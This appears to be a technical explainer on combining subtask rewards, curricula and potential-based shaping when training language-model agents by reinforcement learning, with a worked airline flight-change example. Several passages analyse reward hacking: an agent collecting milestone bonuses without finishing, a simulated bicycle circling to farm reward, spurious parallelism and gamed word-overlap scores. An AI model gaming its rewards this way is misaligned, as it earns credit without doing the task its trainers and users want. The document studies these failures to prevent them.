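# Layered subtask rewards and training curricula for language-model agents

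## Training agents by reinforcement learning, and the trouble with a single final reward

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task over several turns, calling software tools or talking to a user. Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure makes the outputs that led to high scores more likely. In the simplest setup, the agent receives a single score at the end of each attempt, which is easy to define but often hard to learn from. To make learning easier, developers can add smaller rewards for parts of the work, called subtask rewards. They can also use a curriculum, a rule that sets which tasks the agent practises on at each stage, usually starting with simpler ones.

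### A flight change as an example

A language-model agent handling customer service for an airline might get a message from a customer who wants to fly a day later. The agent looks up her booking, searches for flights, checks the fare rules, makes the change in the airline's database and tells her the price. This example is modeled on the airline tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents using a database of flights and reservations, tools that read and change it, a document of airline rules, and a second language model that plays the customer.

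A turn is one output of the agent plus the response from a tool or the customer. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt. The policy is the language model, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next output. Because the model samples from those probabilities, eight attempts at the same request yield eight different trajectories. In one, the agent skips the fare rules; in another, it quotes the fare difference but omits the change fee.

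The task reward is 1 if the final database state and the stated price are both right, and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues similarly compute their reward as the product of two checks, one on the database and one on what the agent told the user. An agent that changes the flight correctly but misquotes the price scores 0, the same as an agent that never found the booking. An agent can also score 1 after breaking the rules by acting without the customer's explicit consent.

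### Scoring attempts against each other

A reward of 1 is much more informative on a task that the agent almost never completes than on one that it always completes. Trainers therefore convert rewards into advantages, which measure how much better an action or attempt did than expected and scale the update to the model. Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), it comes from other attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics problems, and *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a common foundation for training agents. The policy makes a group of G attempts, and attempt i, with reward R_i, gets the advantage

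$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Suppose the agent tries the flight change eight times and succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The success gets 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. (Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The numbers shift with the count of successes:

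| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

The trainer then applies an attempt's single advantage value to every token (word or piece of a word) the agent wrote during that attempt. A positive advantage raises the probabilities of those tokens, and a negative one lowers them. To prevent large, sudden changes to the model, clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty discourages drift away from a reference copy of the model.

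*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists some adjustments that agents need. A whole trajectory of 10 to 100 steps counts as one sample. The trainer leaves tool results out of the update because the agent did not write them. Groups are limited to four to eight attempts because each attempt takes a lot of compute, whereas *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question.

Training can work with only a final reward. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks*, Cheng, Mishra and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with GRPO on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the simulated user can also act on the shared system. The average reward on validation tasks rose from about 0.25 early in the run to about 0.44 later. This was a single run with no comparison method, and the figures were read from dashboard screenshots, so the result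 is evidence only that the final reward carried some signal.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method, trains a second model alongside the policy to estimate, at each point of an attempt, how much reward is still to come. It compares outputs with that estimate instead of with other attempts, so advantages can differ between points in one trajectory, but the second model is typically about as large as the policy.

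### No signal, and blurred credit

If all eight attempts at the flight change fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is also 0. The agent learns nothing from these attempts, even though it may have made a different mistake in each one, sometimes near the end.

Long tasks make this outcome common. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) works through an idealised case: a task of H steps, a chance ε of taking the right action at each, and success only if every step is right. The chance of success is then ε^H, and a group of K attempts contains at least one success with probability

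$$q = 1 - (1 - \varepsilon^H)^K$$

so the wait for the first such group averages 1/q groups. At even odds per step, a five-step task like the flight change succeeds once in 32 attempts, and the wait is between four and five groups of eight. With 20 steps at the same odds it is about 131,000 groups. Real agents usually do better than a coin toss at each step and can recover from some errors, so their decline is gentler. It is still steep enough to matter: *Tev* (2026) puts the success rate of an open model, before training on its long tasks, at roughly one in ten or lower.

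Groups whose attempts all receive the same reward also weaken the update from the rest of the batch. The trainer averages the update over all trajectories, including those that contribute zero, so if half of them have zero advantage, the update is half as large as it would be on the useful half alone. In the experiments of *Selective Rollout* (2026), about 40 percent of the training batch had zero advantage. Stopping some attempts midway cut that share to about 28 percent and increased the measured size of the gradient (the raw update) by a factor of 1.16. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) reviews several remedies, including filtering out uniform groups, shifting attempts to other tasks, extracting a signal from the failed answers themselves, and revising failures with the help of known correct answers. Filtering keeps uniform groups from shrinking the average update, but it doesn't help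 the agent learn the hard task it still cannot do.

Once some attempts succeed, a different problem arises, which is credit assignment, or working out which turns or tokens deserve credit or blame for the result. A single number per attempt gives little information about this. Suppose that in one of the failed attempts in the group with one success, the agent finds the booking, picks the right flight, applies the fare rules and makes the change, but forgets the fee. Every token in that attempt gets −0.38, including those in the four correct steps. The attempt that never found the booking also gets −0.38. If the successful attempt included a pointless second flight search, the tokens in that search get +2.65.

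The longer the trajectory, the harder it is to tell from a single final reward which actions helped and which hurt. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) reports that agent trajectories typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns and routinely exceed 100,000 tokens. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 makes the agent fail, the final reward can penalize dozens of correct later actions as heavily as the mistake.

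Blurred credit is noise, though, and it averages out over many attempts. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if the agent looks up the booking correctly in all eight attempts but only one succeeds, the one large push up and the seven small pushes down on that action roughly cancel. Forgetting the fee happens only in failed attempts, so it is only pushed down. With enough attempts, the useful actions separate from the harmful ones, but how many attempts this takes is an open question.

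*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues for sampling many attempts per task. Its subtitle states that outcome-only reinforcement learning can suffice for long interactive tasks, and its training setup uses 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks per update, or 2,880 trajectories. The paper acknowledges that a lone success in a group of n gets a weight of √(n−1), n−1 times the weight of each failure, so the update from a hard task depends on whether one lucky trajectory occurred. A success is less likely to be the only one in a larger group. At a 5 percent success rate, about 83 percent of groups of eight with any success have exactly one, compared with about 40 percent of groups of 32.

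*T1* (2026), on training an agent to work in a computer terminal, reaches the opposite conclusion. Its developers tried GRPO with the same reward and hardware budget and then chose PPO. They reason that each extra attempt at one task displaces an attempt at another, so large groups narrow the range of tasks the agent sees in each update. The overhead of a learned value estimate is bounded, while the overhead of repeated attempts grows with the length of the task. This is a sound argument about limited budgets, and it implies that enough repetition would work with a larger hardware budget.

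Subtask rewards and curricula address these problems in different ways. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) define the reward for an agent's action in three cases: a task reward on completion, a subtask reward for progress at a step, and zero otherwise. Training with only a final reward omits the second case. Suppose a trainer gives 0.1 for finding the right booking, and three of eight failed attempts get that far. Those three get advantages of +1.29 and the other five get −0.77, so the group provides a training signal even though every attempt failed. If the trainer also attaches the reward to the turn that earned it, credit assignment becomes more precise.

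A curriculum changes the tasks and leaves the reward as it is. An agent that never completes a flight change can first practise requests that only require finding a booking or quoting a fare, then move on when it can do those. Some attempts at these easier tasks succeed and some fail, which restores the missing learning signal. A curriculum helps only indirectly with blurred credit, because a short task has fewer turns that could have caused the outcome. With subtask rewards, the agent may become very good at finding bookings but no better at changing flights, while with a curriculum it may spend its training on tasks it has already mastered.

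### Older roots

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who made it a standard term, taught pigeons to peck a disc on the wall by rewarding them first for turning towards it, then for approaching it, and finally only for pecking it. This method combines rewards for partial progress with a curriculum, since the trainer keeps raising the standard. Researchers in reinforcement learning later used the word mostly for the added rewards, and in 1999 they identified a form, potential-based shaping, that leaves the best policy unchanged.

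In the same year, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) gave the standard formulation of the idea of treating a stretch of work as a unit. *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* defined an "option" as a course of action that may last many steps, such as "find the customer's booking". An option consists of the situations in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when it stops. Options underlie the later practice of training a planner that sets subtasks and an executor that carries them out. *When Every Rollout Fails* still uses the term for behaviours that it inserts into an agent's attempts.

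Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named curriculum learning in a 2009 paper of that title. They trained neural networks on easy examples before harder ones, such as regular shapes (squares and circles, for example) before irregular ones, and reported better results than from training on the hard set throughout. These were supervised problems, where the network is given the right answer for every example. An agent that learns from its own attempts has a stronger reason to start with easy tasks, because it may never find a right answer on a task that is too hard.

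### How developers train agents in 2026

In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find that PPO and GRPO dominate current training and that nearly all methods assign credit based on the result of the whole attempt. Their survey treats reward shaping, curriculum learning and hierarchical reinforcement learning, the field that grew around options, as separate branches of design.

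The report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), an open model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a three-stage recipe that its developers call standard. The model first imitates worked examples (supervised fine-tuning), then trains by reinforcement learning on large numbers of machine-made tasks with automatic checks, using groups of attempts as in GRPO. Finally, it learns from more than 40 specialised teacher models (distillation). The developers introduced no new training algorithm and credit essentially all the gains to the tasks and environments, including the calibration of difficulty. When a coding task's checks are too easy or too hard, a repair agent adjusts them. In addition to rewarding final success, the developers subtract a penalty for long reasoning and, when training several agents to work as a team, add a bonus for delegating and communicating.

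*K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on another family of open models, uses a pass/fail reward for coding tasks. Its developers turn past changes to public software projects into tasks, and accept a task only if its tests fail on the original code and pass with the known solution. Some accepted tasks still have missing packages or tests that never run, and the reward can't distinguish these from hard tasks because repeated attempts at either kind can all score zero. The developers therefore ran an agent on each accepted task and had a language model inspect the trajectory for signs that the task was broken. Of roughly 64,000 validated environments, they rated 38,000 as high quality and trained on those.

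## Ways to combine subtask rewards with the task reward

Training an agent requires one reward per output, so a trainer who scores subtasks as well as the whole task has to combine the scores. The simplest method is a weighted sum. A trainer can also give subtask rewards only when the whole task succeeds (gating), normalise each reward before adding them, or lower the subtask weights to zero over training (annealing). These methods differ in which behaviour is rewarded most and in how much the agent can learn from failed attempts.

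### Weighted sums

With a weighted sum, the reward for an attempt is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \sum_k w_k r_k$$

where r_k is the score for subtask k and w_k is its weight. This lets the agent learn from a group of failures, but it also lets the agent earn reward without ever finishing.

Suppose the trainer of the airline agent rewards four milestones: finding the booking, finding a suitable new flight, checking the fare rules, and writing the change to the database. Each is worth b, and completing the whole task is worth 1. Under a bold plan, the agent tries to carry the request through. It succeeds 40 percent of the time and collects all four milestones, and otherwise it gets stuck after finding the booking. Under a cautious plan, it always collects the first three milestones, then hands the customer to a human colleague without changing anything. The expected rewards are

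$$\text{bold: } 0.4(1 + 4b) + 0.6b = 0.4 + 2.2b \qquad \text{cautious: } 3b$$

At b = 0.1, the bold plan earns 0.62 and the cautious plan earns 0.30. At b = 0.5, both earn 1.5. Above b = 0.5, training favours the cautious plan, which never changes a flight.

The threshold depends heavily on how good the agent already is. If the bold plan succeeds with probability p, the cautious plan wins once b exceeds p / (2 − 3p):

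| Success rate of the bold plan | Cautious plan wins when b exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.14 |
| 40% | 0.50 |
| 60% | 3.00 |
| 67% or more | never |

A weight of 0.1 favours the cautious plan until the bold plan succeeds about 15 percent of the time, even though all four milestones together are worth less than half the task reward. The danger is therefore greatest early in training and on hard tasks, which are also the cases where a trainer has the most reason to add subtask rewards.

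In practice, developers pick the weights by trial and error. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed 84 papers and systems and found that every weighted combination of rewards in them was hand-tuned. None had a mechanism for rebalancing the weights during training.

Tuning the weights may not be enough either. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that when one reward is much easier to earn than the others, the model often concentrates on it whatever the weights. They found that even a very large gap between the weights sometimes fails to correct this.

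### Gates

A gate pays the subtask rewards only if some condition holds, usually that the whole task succeeded:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{task}} > 0] \sum_k w_k r_k$$

𝟙 is 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. In the flight example, the cautious plan now gets a reward of 0 and the bold plan gets 0.4 + 1.6b, so the bold plan has the higher reward at every weight.

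The subtask rewards still rank the successful attempts. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, but in one of them the agent skipped the fare rules and guessed the right price. With b = 0.1, the rewards are 1.4, 1.3, 0 and 0, and the GRPO advantages are +1.07, +0.92, −1.00 and −1.00. With the task reward alone, both successful attempts would get an advantage of +1.

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, tested a gate on a model that judges other models' answers. The judge gets a question and two long answers, searches Wikipedia, scientific papers or medical literature for evidence, and picks the better answer. The reward is

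$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + \text{sign}(R_{\text{EM}}) \cdot \lambda \cdot R_{\text{tool}}$$

where R_EM is 1 for the right pick and 0 for the wrong one, R_tool scores the choice of search tools, and the sign term is 1 only when R_EM is positive.

When Hu and colleagues dropped the tool reward and trained on the final pick alone, the judge wrote shorter responses, avoided the search tools and guessed from memory, and its accuracy fell. When they kept the tool reward but removed the gate, the judge searched far too much in both training and evaluation. They think this happened because good tool choices earned a large reward even when the pick was wrong. With the gate in place, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 made no significant difference (average accuracy was 89.60 and 86.90 percent, respectively), so a gated weight needs less tuning. Hu and colleagues describe both problems in words and training curves,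 without accuracy figures, so it is hard to tell how much each affected accuracy.

Liu, Dong and colleagues recommend a more general form of the same remedy, in which an easy reward counts only once a harder one reaches a threshold t. In their experiments, models trained this way did better on the prioritised objective than models trained with only a larger weight on it. With this condition in place, smaller adjustments to the weights also had the intended effect.

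The drawback of a gate is that a group in which every attempt fails gives no learning signal, even if some attempts found the booking. A final-only reward has the same drawback.

This drawback hardly arises in *OpenReward*. A judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, so all five attempts in a group fail only about 3 percent of the time. If an agent succeeded once in a hundred attempts, all five would fail in 95 percent of groups. The ablation is good evidence that a gate prevents over-searching, but it provides little evidence about agents that rarely succeed.

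### Gates that open in stages

A gate can also run in the opposite direction, with the easy reward always available and the harder ones locked behind it. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Agentic RL with Progressive Reward Shaping and Value-based Sampling Policy Optimization*, built such a reward for agents that search for information and answer questions. Its general form is

$$R = R_1 + \mathbb{1}[R_1 \ge \epsilon_1]\,\sigma(R_2) + \mathbb{1}[R_1 \ge \epsilon_1, R_2 \ge \epsilon_2]\,\sigma(R_3) + \dots$$

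where each ε is a threshold and σ squeezes a score into the range between 0 and 1, so unlocking a stage always adds something.

For short answers, the agent gets −1 if software cannot parse one of its tool calls, 0 if the tool calls parse but the final answer doesn't, and 1 if everything parses. Correct formatting adds 0.1. Only an attempt that parses completely can also earn an answer score, from 0 to 1, for overlap with the reference answer. A well-formed wrong answer can score 1.1, and a well-formed right one 2.1. For long answers, models can exploit word overlap, so a language-model judge first checks for invented facts, and overlap counts only if the answer passes.

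No weight falls over time, although the name might suggest annealing. The stages depend on what the agent achieves in each attempt, so a strong agent works on the last stage from the start. Failed attempts still produce a signal, and the agent gains nothing by stopping early unless continuing could lower its score for an earlier stage. That can happen here, because one malformed call drops the first score from 1 to −1, and every extra search is another chance to make one.

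The comparison is with GRPO on a plain 0–1 reward, in percent:

| Model and measure | 0–1 reward | Staged reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, short answers correct | 33.90 | 34.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, short answers correct | 38.55 | 38.97 |
| Qwen3-8B, long answers match reference | 51.80 | 52.46 |
| Qwen3-14B, long answers match reference | 72.55 | 73.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, long answers free of invented facts | 68.73 | 83.86 |
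| Qwen3-14B, long answers free of invented facts | 89.25 | 90.77 |

Most of these gains are small. The one large gain comes entirely from questions with several parts, where the pass rate rose from 11.67 to 76.67 percent; on the other two kinds of question it fell by three to four points. Su and colleagues also found that about 60 percent of tasks in each batch gave no learning signal under the 0–1 reward, and that the staged reward cut this share greatly. Yet correctness rose by less than one point in all four comparisons. Much of the added signal presumably taught the agent to produce well-formed output. The experiments don't include a version with the same reward components but no thresholds, so it's unclear whether the staging itself helped.

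### Balancing step scores against the outcome

Instead of switching subtask rewards off after a failure, a trainer can shift them so that they never become positive. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, do this in a method called Principle Process Reward (PPR). They trained a language model to score each step of a search agent's work from 0 to 1, using principles such as whether the search query is sensible and whether the agent extracted the right information. Their normalisation rule, ReNorm, combines the score s_t of step t with the outcome r_o, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one:

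$$r_t = s_t + r_o - 1$$

A good step with a score of 0.8 earns +0.8 if the final answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong. A poor step with a score of 0.2 earns +0.2 if the answer is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. No step in a failed attempt earns positive reward, but good steps still lose less than bad ones, so the agent gets some guidance from failures that a gate would discard.

The formula comes from subtracting each score's average and assuming that both averages are one half. This assumption is far off for a weak agent. If 10 percent of answers are right and steps score 0.5 on average, the average step earns −0.4. Because the rewards add up over an attempt, an agent that is likely to fail loses less by taking fewer steps, while one that is likely to succeed gains by taking more. The agents in the experiments had at most two or three turns, so there was little room for either problem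 to appear.

Xu and colleagues compared several ways of combining the scores on a 3-billion-parameter model. The figures are the average share of correct answers on three question sets:

| Combination | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Raw step scores at each step, no normalisation | 38.4% |
| Step scores rescaled to match the size of the outcome reward | 43.6% |
| Sum of step scores added to the outcome reward | 44.6% |
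| ReNorm | 49.1% |

Search-R1, an agent trained on the final answer alone, averaged 42.9 percent on the same sets in the paper's reproduction. The raw step scores therefore hurt performance, and a plain sum was only slightly better than using no step scores. The quality of the scores mattered as much as the rule for combining them, since performance dropped to 35.5 percent without the principles.

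### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO normalises rewards within a group of attempts, which can hide differences in the size of the rewards when the trainer adds them up first. Suppose the airline agent makes two attempts at a request, and each attempt gets one point for a correct database and one for a correct price. In one group the attempts earn 0 and 1 points. In another they earn 0 and 2, because the better attempt got both right. Using the sample standard deviation, both groups produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap, so an attempt that gets both parts right is reinforced no more strongly than one that gets only one right.

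Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), the method that Liu, Dong and colleagues developed at NVIDIA, normalises each reward before adding:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k \, \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

The group with 0 and 1 points still gets ±0.71. In the group with 0 and 2 points, each reward contributes ±0.71, for a total of ±1.41. GDPO then normalises the totals over the whole batch, which keeps updates from growing with the number of rewards.

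The GDPO paper also claims that the method helps when three attempts earn equal totals in different ways, for example (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. The separate advantages are non-zero, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added. GDPO's combined advantages can reflect the size of a success, but they can't distinguish between attempts when two equally weighted rewards mirror each other.

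A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on tool calling scored higher for both correctness and format with GDPO than with GRPO, in five runs per method. In mathematics, where the second reward was for keeping answers short, accuracy on problems from AIME, a US school competition, was up to 6.3 percent higher with GDPO. Correctness began to decline after about 400 training steps with GRPO but kept rising with GDPO. Only removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation matched GDPO's gain in tool-calling correctness, but the model failed to learn the format.

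Normalising each reward separately removes the effect of a weight applied beforehand, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. If half the attempts in a group reach a milestone, those attempts get an advantage of +1 (using the population standard deviation) whether the milestone is worth 0.1 or 10. The trainer therefore has to apply the weight after normalising, as in the formula above.

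It also doesn't remove the problem of the cautious plan. If two of the bold attempts succeed in a group of five bold and five cautious ones, the bold attempts average +0.50 on the task reward and −0.36 on the milestone count, while the cautious ones average −0.50 and +0.36. With equal weights, the bold plan scores higher. But if only one bold attempt succeeds in a group of ten bold and ten cautious ones, the bold attempts average +0.23 on the task reward and −0.80 on the milestone count, and the cautious plan scores higher at any milestone weight above 0.29.

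Several teams have since adopted the method for agents. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) use it in *E3-ORCH* to train a model that delegates work to other agents, with separate rewards for performance, cost and well-formed plans. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes a search agent trained with GDPO. The tool-using agent in *ParaAgent* (2026) learns from three reward components, normalised separately and weighted 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25. By the calculation above, a weight of 0.5 would be too high for an airline agent whose bold plan succeeds one time in ten.

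### Annealing

With annealing, the trainer starts with a subtask reward and then lowers its weight, usually to zero:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(t)\, r_{\text{sub}}, \qquad \lambda(t) \to 0$$

A schedule phases out the subtask reward after it has helped the agent start learning, so only the task reward remains by the end of training. Potential-based shaping has a similar aim, but the form of its added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so it needs no schedule.

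The best-known example among agents is Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It can act as an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts and creates subagents to work on them in parallel. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the orchestrator's reward as

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

where r_perf is the task reward, r_parallel rewards creating subagents, and r_finish rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The developers train only the orchestrator and keep the subagents fixed, so a change in the result is easier to trace to how the orchestrator divided the work.

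Each added reward addresses a different failure. Without r_parallel, the orchestrator tends to settle into doing everything itself, which the developers call serial collapse. But rewarding the creation of subagents encourages the orchestrator to create many of them without dividing the task sensibly, which the developers call spurious parallelism. To counter this, r_finish rewards completed subtasks. An orchestrator could still collect both rewards by handing out trivial subtasks, so the developers lower λ1 and λ2 to zero to make the final policy optimise the task itself. In the launch announcement, Kimi's developers describe this as encouraging parallelism early and gradually shifting the focus to task success.

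The starting weights and the schedule were not published. Zhang notes that the public material also lacks the ablations and training details needed to reproduce the method. Zhang found no principled way in the survey to set such a schedule, and suggests tying the weights to a measure of the agent's progress instead of the number of training steps.

It is also hard to know how much annealing contributed, because the developers encouraged parallel work in other ways. They chose tasks that are difficult to finish one step at a time, and they limited "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent at each stage. If three subagents take 4, 6 and 10 steps in parallel, the stage counts as 10 critical steps instead of 20, plus the orchestrator's own steps in either case. Parallelism and accuracy both kept rising during training. If the annealed weights were already near zero by then, this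 would be strong evidence that the orchestrator had learned to use parallel work because it improved results, but we can't check that without the annealing schedule.

Annealing can fail if the agent stops exploring too soon. Suppose the milestones in the flight example start at b = 0.6, so the agent learns the cautious plan. Once b drops below 0.5, the bold plan earns more, but by then the agent may try it only once in a hundred attempts. If the bold plan succeeds 40 percent of the time, only about 3 percent of groups of eight attempts would contain a bold success. In most of the other groups, all eight attempts are cautious and earn the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them even if b is lowered further.

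When every attempt in a group fails the task, GRPO cancels the effect of a small subtask weight because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Attempts that find the booking get the same advantage whether finding it is worth 0.1 or 0.001, and this changes only when the weight is practically zero. Kimi K2.5's training avoids the problem by subtracting the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A trainer using GDPO can also avoid it by lowering the weights applied after normalisation.

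### Using subtask rewards only to find good attempts

A trainer can also keep subtask rewards out of the main agent's objective from the start. Reward-Swap Policy Optimization, developed at Tencent (*RSPO*; Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), trains a copy of the agent on dense rewards for a number of steps. The copy then attempts tasks, and the task reward replaces the dense rewards on those attempts. The main agent learns from a mixture of its own attempts and the copy's, all scored by task success. The cycle then repeats from the updated agent.

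In a batch of 16 attempts, 14 come from the main agent and two are chosen from the copy's stored attempts with the highest task rewards. The copy's share is small because PPO and GRPO are designed for attempts from the policy they are updating, and too many from elsewhere can make training unstable. Liu, Guo and colleagues also adjust the clipping rule for the copy's attempts. Otherwise, the rule would discard useful updates just because the copy's probabilities differ from the main agent's.

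The dense rewards come from a model that assigns each step a score between −1 and 1. The model is trained on past attempts so that the step scores in each attempt add up to the final reward. Many sets of step scores have the same sum, so the model can predict the total well and still credit the wrong steps. These errors affect only which attempts the copy finds, whereas under a weighted sum they would directly change what the agent learns to do.

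With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RSPO raised success rates on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulation, by 5.7 percent over GRPO and 8.6 percent over PPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the gains were 5.5 and 12 percent. All three methods used the same batch size, but this doesn't mean they used equal compute, because RSPO also has to train the copy and run its attempts.

RSPO avoids rewarding the cautious plan, and it can help with tasks where the main agent always fails if the copy sometimes succeeds. If the copy learns only to find bookings and never changes a flight, all of its attempts get a task reward of zero after the swap, and the main agent has no successful attempts to learn from.

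## When added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a trainer can add rewards of a certain form to any task without changing which policy is best. Their paper, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this method as potential-based shaping. The trainer gives every state a score, called its potential, then rewards the agent when the score rises and penalizes it when the score falls. A state is everything that affects what can happen next. For the airline agent, it includes the conversation so far and the contents of the database.

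### The bicycle that rode in a loop

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. They added a reward that seemed reasonable, but the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect it repeatedly, as Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) recount in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*.

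Suppose a trainer gives a reward of 0.01 for every metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal, no penalty for riding away, and a reward of 1 for arriving. If the goal is 1,000 metres away, riding straight to it earns 10 + 1 = 11. Riding in a circle 30 metres across earns about 0.30 per lap, because the bicycle gets 30 metres closer on one half of the lap and there is no penalty on the other half. After 37 laps, the circling agent has earned more than the one that arrived.

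If the trainer also subtracts 0.01 for every metre the bicycle moves away, the total reward for each lap is zero. The reward now depends only on the change in distance, so the agent can't gain reward by undoing and repeating its progress.

### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ(s) be the potential of state s. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the trainer adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

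to the ordinary reward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 1, all rewards count equally and F is simply the change in potential.

The proof adds up these rewards over an attempt that passes through states s_0, s_1, …, s_T:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

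Every potential in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s_0), which the agent can't influence because the starting state is set before it acts. Every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The same argument works from any later state. Behboudian and colleagues write it as

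$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

where Q(s,a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and Q′ is the same quantity with the added rewards. Every action available in s loses the same Φ(s), so the best action remains the best.

The proof holds even if the potential is inaccurate. Müller and Kudenko (2025) also describe a converse in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If a trainer knows nothing about a task's rewards or how one state leads to another, only shaping equivalent to this form is guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged.

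The final potential must be zero. Müller and Kudenko point out that this applies even when training cuts an attempt off after a fixed number of steps. Otherwise, an agent could reach a state with high potential, wait for the time limit, and keep the added reward.

This condition is easy to overlook. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) checked the theorem on a three-state task using deliberately bad potentials, some of them 10 to 20 times as large as the task's rewards. The best policy stayed the same each time. But a constant potential of 1 lowered that policy's value by 0.19, whereas the theorem gives a drop of 1, so the final state can't have had a potential of zero. The check succeeded because of the particular potentials they chose. In the same task, a final potential below about −1.7 would have made it better never to finish.

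### The cautious plan with a potential

In the airline example, kept bonuses of more than b = 0.5 per milestone made the cautious plan of handing the customer to a colleague more rewarding than trying to change the flight. To turn the bonuses into a potential, the trainer sets Φ to b times the number of milestones reached so far, and to zero once the attempt ends. With b = 0.6 and γ = 1, the rewards are:

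| Turn | Cautious, bonuses kept | Cautious, potential | Bold success, bonuses kept | Bold success, potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the booking | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Find a new flight | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Check the fare rules | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Write the change | – | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Final turn | 0 | −1.8 | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| Total | 1.8 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The bold plan succeeds 40 percent of the time. With kept bonuses, it averages 1.72, less than the cautious plan's 1.8. With the potential, a bold attempt that gets stuck after finding the booking gains 0.6 and then loses it, so the bold plan averages 0.4 and the cautious plan gets 0. These averages equal the plans' success rates for any b.

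### What remains under GRPO

GRPO, in its basic form, gives each attempt a single advantage based on its total reward. With γ = 1, potential-based shaping adds −Φ(s_0) to that total. All attempts in a group start from the same state, so their totals all shift by the same amount, and GRPO removes the shift when it subtracts the group mean. The shift doesn't change the standard deviation, so the advantages are exactly the same as with the task reward alone.

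Potential-based shaping can't help when every attempt in a group fails. If attempts keep a bonus for finding the booking, the failed attempts that found it score higher than those that didn't. With a potential, all the failed attempts have the same total reward, so each has an advantage of 0. The trainer avoids rewarding the cautious plan but gets no signal from partial progress.

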